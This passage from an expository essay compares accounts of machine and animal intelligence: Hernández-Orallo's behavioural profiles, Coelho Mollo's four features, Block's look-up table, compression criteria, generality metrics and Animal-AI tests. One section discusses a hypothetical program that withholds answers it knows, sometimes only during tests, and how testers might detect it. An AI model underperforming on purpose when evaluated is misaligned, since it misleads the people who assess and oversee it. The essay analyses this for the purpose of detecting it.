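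With animals the problem is often boldness. Two chimpanzees may be equally good at telling a working tool from a useless one, but if one won't approach unfamiliar apparatus, it will get no reward. In the comparison of apes and children described earlier, bolder apes did better on the physical tasks. This is only a correlation, and it could also arise if success makes apes bolder.

As an artificial example, suppose two copies of a simple learning program can each press two buttons. Both start with the first button, which gives a reward of 0.5 each time, and normally press whichever button has given better rewards so far. The only difference is that one copy picks a button at random 10 per cent of the time. If the second button gives a reward of 1, that copy soon discovers this and then averages 0.975 per press, while the other always gets 0.5. If the second button instead gives −1, the exploring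 copy averages only 0.425 and the other still gets 0.5.

One could call the first copy more curious, if this means only that it tries things out more often. This tendency helps with one pair of buttons and hurts with the other, whereas having more of an ability would not hurt with either. Hernández-Orallo and others later based their mathematics of propensities on this difference. A tester could average over many environments and let curiosity affect the score, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. The score would be fair to both copies, but it wouldn't predict which of them will do better with a new pair of buttons.

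Some psychologists question whether ability and personality are separate. Scientific American's *How Does IQ Relate to Personality?* presents IQ as a personality trait. It cites the personality neuroscientist Colin DeYoung, who points out that many personality traits involve cognitive processes and abilities. Like Kyllonen and Kell, it attributes much of the apparent difference to how psychologists test the two. Ziegler and colleagues, in a call for research quoted by the Personality Project, make a more modest case for combining them, which is that work on both has been fairly successful at predicting what people do. Either argument supports a wide notion of behaviour. But if DeYoung is right, it may be impossible to divide a test score cleanly into parts due to reasoning and persistence, as the puzzle example did.

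Hernández-Orallo also connects behavioural features with safety, although his blog post gives personality a smaller part than one might expect. He lists common worries about AI, such as systems that follow a goal too literally or prevent their designers from changing it. He argues that an autonomous system needs intelligence to foresee consequences, understand the law or notice manipulation, and suggests that people should worry about "supersilly robots" in the near term, which makes lack of ability the main danger. But a system could foresee the harm and go ahead anyway, and no test of foresight would reveal this. By the end of the post, he calls for evaluating personality traits as well as abilities, which better fits the worries he started with.

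### Useful scores and scores that mirror a structure

Measuring all these features requires deciding what a score is supposed to be. In *Mind the Step* (2017), the book's second chapter, Hernández-Orallo distinguishes pragmatic from representational measurement, and writes that the two differ greatly in explanatory power, applicability and accuracy. A pragmatic score is one that proves useful, for example by predicting who will do well in a job. A representational score reflects a real structure, so relations between the numbers correspond to relations between the things measured. Length is the standard example, since two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as one two-metre rod.

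An earlier paper by Hernández-Orallo, *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* (2013), gives a good example of a purely pragmatic score. It discusses a study that predicted people's intelligence from their social network profiles. The predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with measured intelligence, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation between people. Among the best predictors of high intelligence were liking "Science", "Thunderstorms" and "Curly Fries". A recruiter might find the score useful without believing that liking curly fries has anything to do with reasoning, particularly as people do not notice that anyone is testing them.

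Hernández-Orallo worried about what would happen once some of the users were bots. Designers sometimes build bots from recorded human behaviour, and a bot built from intelligent people's records could have an intelligent-looking profile without being intelligent. Other bots might learn which signals the estimate relies on and imitate them. People could cheat too, by liking "Science" or letting a bot run their account. The score is useful only while the link between liking fries and intelligence holds, and there is no reason for it to hold outside the population in which researchers found it.

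The difficulty scale of the C-test is closer to representational measurement, because its units reflect the length of a search, regardless of who performs it. In 2016, Hernández-Orallo wanted to measure abilities in the same way. He rejected the old saying that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure, and wanted each ability to be a property of a class of tasks, defined in computational terms. Scores would then not be relative to a population, except for social abilities.

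The wide notion of behaviour needs different kinds of measurement for different claims. A pragmatic score for persistence is enough to predict whether a particular robot will give up on a task. Saying that a dog and a robot are equally persistent requires representational measurement, because the score has to mean the same thing for both. The project of putting all systems on one scale consists largely of comparisons like this.

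For abilities, such numbers could reflect the difficulty of the tasks a subject can solve. Difficulty helps much less with personality, because being bolder does not mean solving harder tasks. A tester could count how many failed attempts a subject makes before it stops, and might get 50 for both the dog and the robot. But the dog may have kept trying because it was hungry, and the robot because its program contains a loop that runs 50 times.

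Biologists have faced the same problem in classifying species. In the same chapter, Hernández-Orallo recalls that they could group parrots with pigeons because of an evident affinity, or seals with penguins by analogy, and that different ideas of similarity produced different classifications. DNA has only recently given them another basis. The dog and the robot may resemble each other only by analogy, as seals and penguins do. The tester can investigate this from their behaviour alone, by checking whether persistence rises with a bigger reward and falls as the task becomes more tiring. If the dog's count changes and the robot's stays at 50, the two scores do not measure the same feature.

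### Features that change over time

For most of the book, Hernández-Orallo treats subjects as static, because he takes a behavioural feature to describe how a subject behaves in general. But he calls it short-sighted to think that subjects never change, so *Cognitive Development and Potential* adds a second way of arranging abilities. The static arrangement groups tasks into abilities at each level of difficulty, while the developmental one shows how abilities change and which of them lead to others.

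Some abilities seem to depend on earlier ones. Hernández-Orallo suggested in 2016 that this order is to some extent the same for every kind of subject, since it seems hard to multiply without being able to add. He said the theory was at a very early stage. Machines can break the pattern in small cases, because a program with a stored multiplication table gives correct products without being able to add.

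In *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom* (2013), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that animals and people are often judged by what they could become as they develop. They describe a potential ability in terms of how quickly a subject would acquire the ability and how likely it is to do so, both of which depend on its environment and training.

Speed is essential here. In the chapter on development, Hernández-Orallo asks whether a universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program, could acquire any ability with the right education if speed didn't matter. He asks the same about people, who are in a way universal machines themselves. He would find it comforting if the answers were yes, at least in theory, but every general-purpose computer would then have the same unlimited potential, which would be less welcome for measurement. There is a possible solution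 in the chapter's epigraph, where Spearman compares *g* first with energy and then, as an improvement, with power, which is energy divided by time.

Even with speed included, potential is hard to express as one number. Suppose one learner has a 60 per cent chance of picking up a skill within 10 lessons and never picks it up later. Another makes no visible progress for 40 lessons but has a 90 per cent chance of having the skill after 50. The first has more potential if the course lasts 20 lessons, and the second if it lasts 50. A tester who stopped after 20 lessons would see no progress in the second learner. Potential is the behavioural feature furthest removed from overt behaviour, because the acts that would show it have not happened yet. It is easier to test in machines than in children, because a tester can often copy a program, train the copies in different ways and compare the results.

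### What reviewers praised and doubted

The book won the 2018 PROSE Award for Computing and Information Sciences, and Cambridge University Press quotes favourable comments on its page for it. Detterman, who had challenged IBM's Watson to take an IQ test, calls it "a vital achievement and necessary first step" towards uniting research on human and artificial intelligence. Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg writes that, to her knowledge, nobody had previously combined AI, psychometrics and comparative psychology in one perspective on intelligence. Robert Greene praised its range of scholarship in PsycCRITIQUES, and Stephen Cave, in the Financial Times, saw it as an important step towards a less human-centred understanding of intelligence.

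Publishers pick favourable comments, and some of these people were close to the work. Dowe, who also contributed a comment, had written many of the underlying papers with Hernández-Orallo. Cave was executive director of the Cambridge centre where Hernández-Orallo is now Director of Research.

The blog Bayesian Investor published a more mixed review. The reviewer thought that the best parts, which bring new rigour to psychometrics, came close to Judea Pearl's *Causality*, a standard work on cause and effect. But the reviewer also found that much of the book surveys existing research, that it is sometimes poorly focused, and that it achieves less of what its author set out to do than Pearl's does. The C-test impressed the reviewer most, because it has an objective rule for correct answers, objective units and almost no arbitrary cultural bias apart from the alphabet and its order, but the reviewer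 was then disappointed to read about the Perl program.

The reviewer also disputed Hernández-Orallo's view that skill at compressing data is not an adequate measure of intelligence. Hernández-Orallo's clearest evidence was that some algorithms beat people at lossless compression, which preserves every detail, without being more intelligent. The reviewer replied that this comparison is unfair because people are much better at lossy compression, such as remembering the gist of a story. This weakens the comparison with people, but an unintelligent program that compresses well is still a counterexample to using lossless compression alone as a measure of intelligence.

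According to the book, the resources needed for at least one part of intelligence grow exponentially with equal steps on an objective scale. The reviewer went further and inferred that the same is generally true of equal steps in IQ. This inference is less secure, because IQ points measure a person's place in a reference group rather than the number of steps in a search.

In a footnote, the reviewer called subjects' motivation to score well "a messy subject, and mostly beyond the scope of the book". This is a notable gap in a project that includes personality, because motivation is one of the main reasons equally able subjects score differently.

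*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes measuring and classifying every system in the machine kingdom at once as "a colossally difficult endeavour". It finds that psychologically inspired methods become more suitable as AI systems grow more general and more like agents, but warns that simple adaptations of cognitive science experiments will fail if researchers apply them directly to AI.

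## The rival account that counts only overt behaviour (2022)

Hernández-Orallo set out to measure many features of many kinds of system, whereas Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, wanted to find a notion of intelligence that psychologists, neuroscientists, AI researchers and students of animal behaviour could share. He thinks the notion is worth keeping if it serves a purpose that related notions don't. He admits, though, that he is tempted to drop the word, since researchers have studied intelligence for at least a century and still struggle to say what it is.

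### Five requirements and four features

Coelho Mollo sets five requirements, or desiderata. The notion must not favour one species in advance, for example by making language or chess the criterion. It must not favour living things over artefacts, or the reverse. It must also allow for multiple realisability, the possibility that quite different mechanisms produce intelligence. Research might one day show that intelligence needs a particular internal organisation, but he thinks nobody should assume so at the start.

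The remaining requirements are about usefulness. Calling a system intelligent should give scientists information that calling it cognitive or rational would not. The notion of intelligence should also refine how researchers already use the word, without departing too far from it.

Scientists have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence, and Coelho Mollo found that the same few features keep recurring in them. He turned these into a description of behaviour. An intelligent system, in his account, is one whose behaviour is often enough

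- general, meaning appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- flexible, meaning that it changes appropriately when circumstances are changed, new or uncertain;
- goal-directed, meaning appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, meaning that it changes appropriately in light of the system's earlier dealings with the world.

A delivery robot that takes another route when its usual corridor is blocked is flexible. If it remembers the blockage and sets out by the other route the next morning, it is also adaptive. If it can only deliver parcels in one building, it isn't very general. Coelho Mollo excludes a system that only recognises objects, however many different scenes it can handle, because recognising objects is still one kind of task. The words "often enough" exclude lucky successes.

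He doesn't offer this as a definition. He doubts that most interesting scientific concepts have strict definitions, and calls his account "operational", meaning that researchers can use it to know which behaviour to look for, much as doctors use a list of symptoms.

It is less clear that the five requirements lead to counting only overt behaviour. Coelho Mollo writes only that they "invite" a purely behavioural account. A rule that excluded a single mechanism, such as looking up stored answers, would still allow all others and would not favour any species or origin. His other, practical reason is that behaviour is relatively easy to observe and test.

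### Why intelligence is neither cognition nor rationality

Coelho Mollo defines cognition as the processes inside a system that guide its behaviour, including perception, memory and learning. On the mainstream view, these processes are computations over internal representations, states that stand for things outside the system, such as food or a predator. On a rival view, cognition consists of the processes by which a living thing maintains and organises itself, so even bacteria have it. Coelho Mollo leans towards the mainstream view, but his argument doesn't depend on which of the two is right. He rejects only the narrower view that cognition means reasoning and planning, because cognitive scientists also study habits, innate biases and automatic responses.

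A system can therefore be cognitive without being intelligent. Someone who measures two lines, finds them equal and still sees one as longer undergoes a cognitive process that is neither flexible nor adaptive. If cognition required self-maintenance, a computer might also behave intelligently without being cognitive.

Rationality involves a standard of correctness. Philosophers and psychologists usually apply the word to the reasoning behind a belief, while economists and evolutionary biologists apply it to near-optimal outcomes. Coelho Mollo's example of rationality without intelligence is Deep Blue, which chose winning chess moves but could do nothing else.

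These distinctions also explain why Coelho Mollo wants a threshold. All four features come in degrees, so one could call nearly every system intelligent to some extent. He objects that calling a bacterium slightly intelligent adds little to calling it cognitive. He doesn't rule bacteria out, but they would have to meet the more demanding standard.

Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* takes the more liberal view that even a system with a single function has some intelligence if it performs that function flexibly and adaptively. It recommends this undemanding definition for discussing people, animals and machines in the same terms. The definition also suits measurement better, since a scale can measure intelligence without a line between intelligent and unintelligent, just as a thermometer measures temperature without one between cold and hot.

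Coelho Mollo's case for a threshold also depends on a broad notion of cognition, which is contested. Gough (2023), in *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive*, describes the debate as ongoing and argues that two recent contributions misunderstand its point. If the narrower view of cognition prevailed, calling a bacterium "slightly intelligent" would be informative after all.

### The footnote and the evidence

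Coelho Mollo writes in a footnote that Hernández-Orallo also makes behaviour central to characterising intelligence, for similar reasons, but with "a broader notion of behaviour" that includes personality traits and cognitive processing. Coelho Mollo thanks Hernández-Orallo for feedback on earlier versions of the paper.

The broader notion doesn't require testers to look inside the system. Most of Hernández-Orallo's 2016 survey of AI evaluation covers black-box evaluation, in which the results come "exclusively from the behaviour of the system". People can judge the behaviour, as in the Turing test, or the system can work through a set of problems or play matches against others. White-box evaluation, which relies on analysing the program, suits problems with a provably correct or optimal solution, such as noughts and crosses.

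Even Hernández-Orallo's white-box evaluator reads a program only to find out how well it will perform, not to judge whether it reaches its answers by an intelligent process. A program that looks up the best move in noughts and crosses would get the same perfect score as one that calculates it.

The two accounts therefore accept much the same evidence but differ more in what they infer from it. Hernández-Orallo looks for signs of what a system can do or learn to do. For example, he would infer a memory span from the lists of digits a subject can repeat, and enter that span in the subject's profile. Coelho Mollo could accept the same record, but he would treat memory as part of the explanation of intelligent behaviour, not as part of the behaviour itself.

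But Coelho Mollo's account also requires inference, because, as the philosopher Ned Block points out, ordinary descriptions of behaviour already refer to the mind. The movements that make up a throw might, with a different mental cause, be a dance to get rid of ants. A camera can record the arm moving, but calling the movement goal-directed requires a conjecture about the goal. The same applies to "appropriate", which appears in all four items on Coelho Mollo's list. His notion of behaviour is narrower than Hernández-Orallo's, but it still involves more than recording movements.

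Hernández-Orallo has not always used "behaviour" in its wide sense either. In *Measuring (machine) intelligence universally*, a talk summary that cites nothing later than 2014, he looks ahead to organisations of people and machines and writes that "their behaviour, potential and even personality" will need evaluation. Here he treats personality as additional to behaviour. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about terminology, but the two accounts also differ on some difficult cases.

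### A program that withholds answers

A program might know the answers to a test and choose not to give them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine that believes that acting intelligently is not in its interest. He distinguishes a disposition, which is what a system would do given certain inputs, from a capacity, which is what it would do given those inputs and suitable internal conditions, such as a motive to answer. His machine has the capacity to act intelligently but lacks the disposition.

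Taken literally, Coelho Mollo's account counts only the behaviour a system manifests. A program that always withheld its answers would therefore not qualify as intelligent, though one that withheld them only during tests would still qualify through its behaviour the rest of the time. Selective withholding might even count as flexible and goal-directed.

In another footnote, he offers a way around this. The account can also refer to dispositions, at least on a theory by the philosopher Barbara Vetter that identifies a disposition by what would count as manifesting it, not by a pairing of stimulus and response. The secretive program then has the disposition to answer even if no question on the test brings it out. But once the account counts what the program can answer rather than what it does answer, the tester has to infer that ability from what the program has done, as in ordinary ability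 testing.

Hernández-Orallo's profile can include the ability to answer and the tendency to withhold as separate features. Overt behaviour is sometimes enough to tell them apart. On a test of 20 questions with four options each, a program that knows every answer and always avoids it will score zero. A program that knows nothing and guesses will get about 5 right on average and will score zero only about 0.3 per cent of the time, so a score of zero is good evidence of knowledge.

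A more careful program could ignore what it knows, pick at random and get about 5 right, as the guesser does. The tester could then change the rewards, or ask the questions where the program doesn't expect a test. If nothing worked, the tester would have to inspect the program or give up. The wide notion lets us describe what the program is doing, but it doesn't guarantee that the tester can find evidence of it.

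### A person who cannot act

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Many can still spell words by blinking, and both accounts can accommodate this. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, who discussed Stephen Hawking's limited means of output, would adapt the test to whatever movement the person still has.

Coelho Mollo accepts that when something permanently prevents a person from behaving intelligently, as when they can't move at all, attributing intelligence to them requires grounds other than their own behaviour. Researchers might consider whether the person belongs to a type that typically behaves intelligently, or whether there is reason to think that the person still has the dispositions but can't show them.

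A brain scanner can sometimes let a patient communicate, as it did for Scott Routley, who answered questions through mental imagery. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo can treat the scanner as another interface, because deliberately imagining a scene to mean "yes" conveys an answer just as a blink does. Without a scanner, a tester using Hernández-Orallo's approach has nothing to score, and so can't assess such a patient any better than one using Coelho Mollo's account.

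Coelho Mollo's appeal to types works fairly well for people but less well for a computer with a broken screen, which belongs to many types at once, such as computers in general, programs from one company, and copies of one program. Copies of one program would be the most helpful type, but a tester can run one of those copies on a working machine.

### Block's look-up table

In the cases of withholding and paralysis, intelligence is present without the usual behaviour. Block also described the opposite case, in which the usual behaviour occurs without intelligence. He used it to defend what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the information processing that produces it.

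1. Take the best behavioural definition available: intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything an interviewer might type. Because the definition refers to a capacity, it covers people who withhold answers or are paralysed. Block grants, for the sake of argument, that someone can define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence.
2. A person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour. The number of hour-long conversations in which one side's replies are all sensible is therefore finite too.
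3. A large and clever team could in principle write out all these conversations. To keep them consistent, the team might give the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
4. A simple machine stores the conversations. When the interviewer types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the interviewer's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.
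5. The machine can reply sensibly to anything. According to Block, however, it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance.
6. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not sufficient for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

Block extends the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. If a robot's eyes deliver pictures made of a limited number of black and white dots, it can receive only a finite number of picture sequences in an hour, so its programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for each sequence.

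To support step 5, Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. His games are brilliant, but the intelligence in them is someone else's. Hernández-Orallo made a similar complaint when he credited Deep Blue's research team with beating Garry Kasparov. Block doesn't extend this to every designed machine. If designers built in general methods of learning and solving problems, he would regard the resulting intelligence as the machine's own.

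Block also denies that psychologism is prejudiced in favour of human brains. He imagines Martians who behave just like people but process information very differently, and he would call them intelligent. His conclusion rules out at least one kind of processing but doesn't require any particular kind, so it is compatible with Coelho Mollo's requirement that different mechanisms can produce intelligence.

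The obvious objection is the size of the table. If the interviewer had only three possible remarks at each turn, and the machine stored one reply for each sequence of remarks, three turns would require 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 replies and ten turns would require 88,572. For real conversation, Block assumes 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10^1500 strings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites a later estimate of about 10^22278 entries for 50 exchanges. Both numbers far exceed the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

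Block replies that the table only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. Coelho Mollo makes no such claim. He notes that the laws of nature rule the table out, and he doubts that intuitions about such an outlandish case deserve much weight. But he mainly replies that we should expect an operational account to fail in contrived cases, and that it is adequate if it is fruitful for actual systems and realistic future ones.

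Block had partly anticipated this defence, writing that it would carry some weight if anyone had offered "the slightest reason" to expect a behavioural notion to be fruitful in science. Coelho Mollo tries to give such reasons with his five requirements, so his position is stronger than the ones Block attacked. But the reply also creates a problem, because if a system could show all the symptoms and still lack intelligence, then overt behaviour is evidence of intelligence rather than what intelligence consists in.

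Although the full table is physically impossible, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the laws of nature may permit other ways of merely simulating intelligence. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those in the chatbot ELIZA. The Perl program that passed IQ tests was a real example of something similar, though Coelho Mollo's requirement of generality is enough to exclude it.

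Some philosophers dispute Block's verdict on the table. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour counts against it, rather than the nature of its internal processes. McDermott (2013) proposes ground rules for the thought experiment. One is that nobody may create the table by having sentient beings act out all the possible responses, which seems to exclude a team imagining what Aunt Bertha would say. Another is that it must remain possible for a computer model to account for at least the non-conscious properties of the human mind. The table could then be an "optimized" version of such a model, so it is less obvious that the table is as stupid as a toaster.

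Hernández-Orallo's wide notion of behaviour doesn't help a black-box tester detect the table. A well-programmed machine would repeat seven digits and stumble over the eighth, as Aunt Bertha would. The programmers could also store a pause with each reply. The tester would then infer Aunt Bertha's memory span, processing speed and personality. Coelho Mollo's tester would do no better at first, because each reply depends on everything the interviewer has said so far, so the machine would seem to adapt. An interviewer who came back the next day would find that it had learned nothing from the first conversation, but a larger table could cover both days.

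### Demanding compression as well as good answers

Dowe and Hájek's proposal to add a compression requirement to the Turing test would exclude such machines. They set it out in a technical report, *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (1997), and published a later version in 1998. According to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), the requirement was meant to test whether a machine can learn by induction (finding general patterns in examples). If two programs give the same results, the more compressed one counts as more intelligent.

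Matthew Mahoney went further in 1999 and proposed replacing the Turing test with a test of how well a system compresses text. Legg and Hutter explain that a system that compresses dialogue extremely well must be good at predicting what a person would say next, so it could also pass a Turing test. But Block's programmers could add to their table the answers to any compression exercise short enough to type. To be sure of detecting the table, the examiner has to measure the length of the machine's program and data, and Dowe and Hájek's label "non-behavioural" fits a test that does this.

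Block considered a closely related proposal, to define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) likewise points out that the resources the table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replies that anyone who adds such a condition has conceded his point, because it is a condition on internal processing. He also thinks the condition might exclude people, since human thinking may only postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful, and a cleverly designed table might do the same.

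Block has another counterexample, a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so a longer conversation takes more time but doesn't require a longer program. The computer would avoid the combinatorial explosion, but Block thinks it would not be intelligent. This is much less obvious than his claim that the table is not intelligent, since the simulation computes its replies from a model of someone who thinks.

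Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns a demand for compression into a formula:

intelligence density = log₂ N / C

N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce, meaning outputs that don't help predict one another. C is the length in bits of the system's full description, including its stored data. A table of single-digit multiplications has 100 entries of about 7 bits, so its density is 6.6 / 700, or about 0.01. Choi calculates a density of about 10^−400 for a version of Block's table that covers 100-word conversations with a 10,000-word vocabulary. A program that multiplies numbers of any length keeps the same C while N grows without limit, so its density also grows without limit. Choi says such a system "knows" multiplication.

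The formula also has a consequence that is harder to accept. For Choi, an electronic circuit for adding numbers doesn't know addition but a short program for addition does, even if the two give identical answers to every sum anyone sets them. The circuit needs about twice as many gates to handle numbers twice as long, so its density stays roughly constant. Choi presents this difference as a novel prediction of the theory, but it is also a form of psychologism, because the verdict depends on something other than the answers.

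Dowe and Hájek's requirement has a similar consequence when neither system is a lookup table. It would rank the rat in Legg and Hutter's example above an equally capable person if the rat's brain had the shorter description, a conclusion much like the one they rejected.

Compression may not even be a good sign of the ability to generalise. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, argues within a mathematical model of cognition that compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing the hypothesis most likely to hold for new cases. This undermines the idea that the shorter of two successful programs must be the more intelligent. It doesn't make the table intelligent, though, since a table that already contains every case never has to generalise.

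Roitblat, in *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, goes further and writes that "intelligence is not a property of behavior". He describes language models as guessing the next word or word fragment, and as compressing their input with some loss of detail. Compression alone evidently doesn't persuade him that they are intelligent. But his description doesn't settle whether they are intelligent, because a system could guess the next word by many different internal processes, some much closer to a look-up table than others.

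### What each notion costs

Coelho Mollo's account has no scale. Suppose one robot learns quickly but handles only a few kinds of task, while another handles many kinds but learns slowly. He gives no weights for comparing generality with adaptivity, so his account doesn't determine which robot is more intelligent, or by how much. He would set the threshold according to what is useful for research. A biologist studying fungi and an engineer testing robots might reasonably set different thresholds, which is awkward for a notion meant to be shared between disciplines.

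None of this is a mistake, since he set out to say what researchers should look for, not how to measure it. Hernández-Orallo's scales of difficulty partly fill that gap, although they require choices about which tasks to include and how to weight them.

With the wide notion, the risk is instead that the explanation becomes part of what it is supposed to explain. Suppose a tester measures problem-solving and memory span in a group where the two are uncorrelated, then standardises both scores and adds them to get an "intelligence" score. That score will correlate at about 0.71 with memory span because memory span is half of it. A tester who concluded from this that good memory helps to explain intelligence would be reporting a result of the scoring method.

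Hernández-Orallo can avoid this by keeping the entries in a profile separate, because a tester who reports memory and problem-solving side by side can still check whether one predicts the other. Merging them is riskiest for features such as speed and memory, which psychologists often use to explain why some people solve problems better than others.

Coelho Mollo avoids the problem by first asking whether a system behaves intelligently, and only then what enables it to do so. He finds it plausible that highly general and flexible behaviour comes from representations that the system can store, reuse and combine in new ways, roughly as people combine words into sentences. He considers this a partial explanation at best. Simpler, map-like representations may be enough for finding one's way around, and bodies, tools and other people also contribute to intelligent behaviour.

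In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) asks whether representation-based processing partly drives language models' behaviour. Yetman describes a stalemate between optimists and pessimists who hold very different views of how the models work. With Coelho Mollo's notion, the two camps could agree that a model behaves intelligently and still disagree about the mechanism. If "intelligent" already implied the right kind of processing, they would have to settle how the models work before they could agree on whether to use the word.

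## Measuring generality and inferring abilities from animal tests (2019 to 2023)

Coelho Mollo lists generality among the signs of intelligent behaviour but gives no way to measure it. A year earlier, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) had proposed one in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They argue that the term "general intelligence" mixes up two properties. Capability is the level of difficulty a subject can reach, and generality is how consistently it solves everything up to that level. A savant can be very capable without being general, while an assistant that does a wide range of simple things and nothing else would be general but not very capable.

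### Two numbers from one curve

Both numbers come from the subject's characteristic curve. If ψ(h) is the share of items of difficulty h that the subject solves, capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A subject that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond it has a capability of 5. To get generality, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also weight each success by its difficulty:

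M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

spread S = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality Γ = 1 / S

If the curve drops from 1 to 0 in a single step, 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Replacing a success on an easy item with one on a harder item leaves the area unchanged but increases M, so the spread grows and generality falls.

Suppose three subjects take a test whose items are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. Subject A solves everything below 4, half the items between 4 and 6, and nothing above 6. Subject B solves half the items at every level. Subject C fails everything below 5 and solves everything above it.

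| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Capability Ψ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| M | 13 | 25 | 37.5 |
| Spread S | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Generality Γ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

All three have the same average score and the same capability. A tester who knows an item's difficulty can predict most of A's results, but B has a 50% chance of passing any item. Since spread has the same units as difficulty, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised generality for comparing different tests. It runs from −1 for a subject like C, through 0 for one like B, to 1 for a subject whose results form a single step.

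The new measure rates an agent as more general when its failures are concentrated on hard items, even if it fails some tasks completely. In their example, two agents take six tasks of four items each, and both average 0.625. The first gets some items right in every task but fails every problem from one of four subject areas, including the easy ones. The second fails two tasks completely, but it is more general by the new measure because its failures are concentrated on the hard items. If they checked only whether an agent scores something on every task, the first would look more general.

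Generality in this sense is relative to the set of test items. A program that can only continue letter series could get a perfect generality score on a test made up only of letter series. The score indicates broader generality only if the test covers many kinds of task and puts them all on one scale of difficulty, such as the search effort Hernández-Orallo had proposed earlier.

### People, rats and classifiers

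Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to existing and new data on people, animals and machines. The table gives some of their results, with the correlation between normalised generality and capability in the last column.

| Test | Subjects | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
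| Recognising distorted objects | People, macaques, neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying irises, first difficulty measure | 419 classifiers | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying irises, second difficulty measure | 419 classifiers | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Physical tasks | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |

The letter series came from the C-test, and the 48 people were earlier participants. Two of the programs looked for arithmetic progressions and reached capabilities between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that fitted their pattern but failed simple ones that didn't. The Perl program that passed IQ tests had raised the same problem, but here one can detect it from which series the programs solved, without reading their code. This works only if the test includes enough easy items outside the program's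 speciality.

Low generality doesn't always mean specialisation, because failures on easy items lower the figure whatever their cause. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also reanalysed the trial that had compared people with Q-learning, and found the program more general than the people at a similar capability, perhaps because the people had needed time to work out the task.

Researchers often measure a rat's memory by the number of correct choices it makes in a row before its first mistake, which assumes that memory works up to some capacity and then fails. This may not be a good measure, because the rats' generality was only 0.28 and their performance seems to have declined gradually instead.

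Under Spearman's law of diminishing returns, *g* is weaker among abler subjects. If generality followed the same pattern, the correlations in the last column should be negative. The clearest negative correlation, for the iris classifiers, became slightly positive with another measure of difficulty. There is also little support for a steady rise in generality with ability. The 0.92 for object recognition may result from the experiment's narrow range of difficulties.

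None of this measures *g* itself, and a population with a strong *g* may still contain a few extreme specialists. If difficulty comes from the items themselves, adding copies of a program to the sample can change *g* but not any subject's generality. For chess and video games, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had no such measure of difficulty and derived it from the results of opponents or other players, so generality did depend on the population.

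### Animal tests for learning programs

Animal research already had a broad set of tasks of graded difficulty. In 2019 a group that included Hernández-Orallo released Animal-AI, a simulated arena in which a program takes the place of the animal. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes 300 tasks with three variants each. The program sees the arena as an image from its own position, can move forwards or backwards and turn, and earns points by touching coloured spheres that stand for food. The apparatus consists of walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes.

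In a detour task, the food is behind a barrier or inside a transparent cylinder with openings at the sides, and the subject has to move away from food it can see to reach it. In tests of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight, the food rolls behind a wall and the subject has to go and look in the right place. An experimenter can stop an animal after its first choice, but nobody intervenes in the simulation, so the designers start the program on a raised platform that it can leave but not climb back onto.

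Sixty teams spent four months preparing programs for the Animal-AI Olympics. They could build any training arenas from the objects used in the tests, but they never saw the test tasks and learned only how many their program had passed. Most used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. The winner, Denys Makoviichuk, added a small reward for moving upwards so that his program would seek out ramps.

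Crosby and colleagues compared the entries with a simple hand-written program that moves towards food and away from danger by adding up the coloured pixels on each side of its view. The table shows the percentage of tests passed in some of the 12 categories. The average covers only entries that beat the hand-written program overall.

| Category | Hand-written program | Average entry | Best entry in category |
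|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two visible options | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Telling larger from smaller quantities | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Detours | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Finding food by elimination | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |

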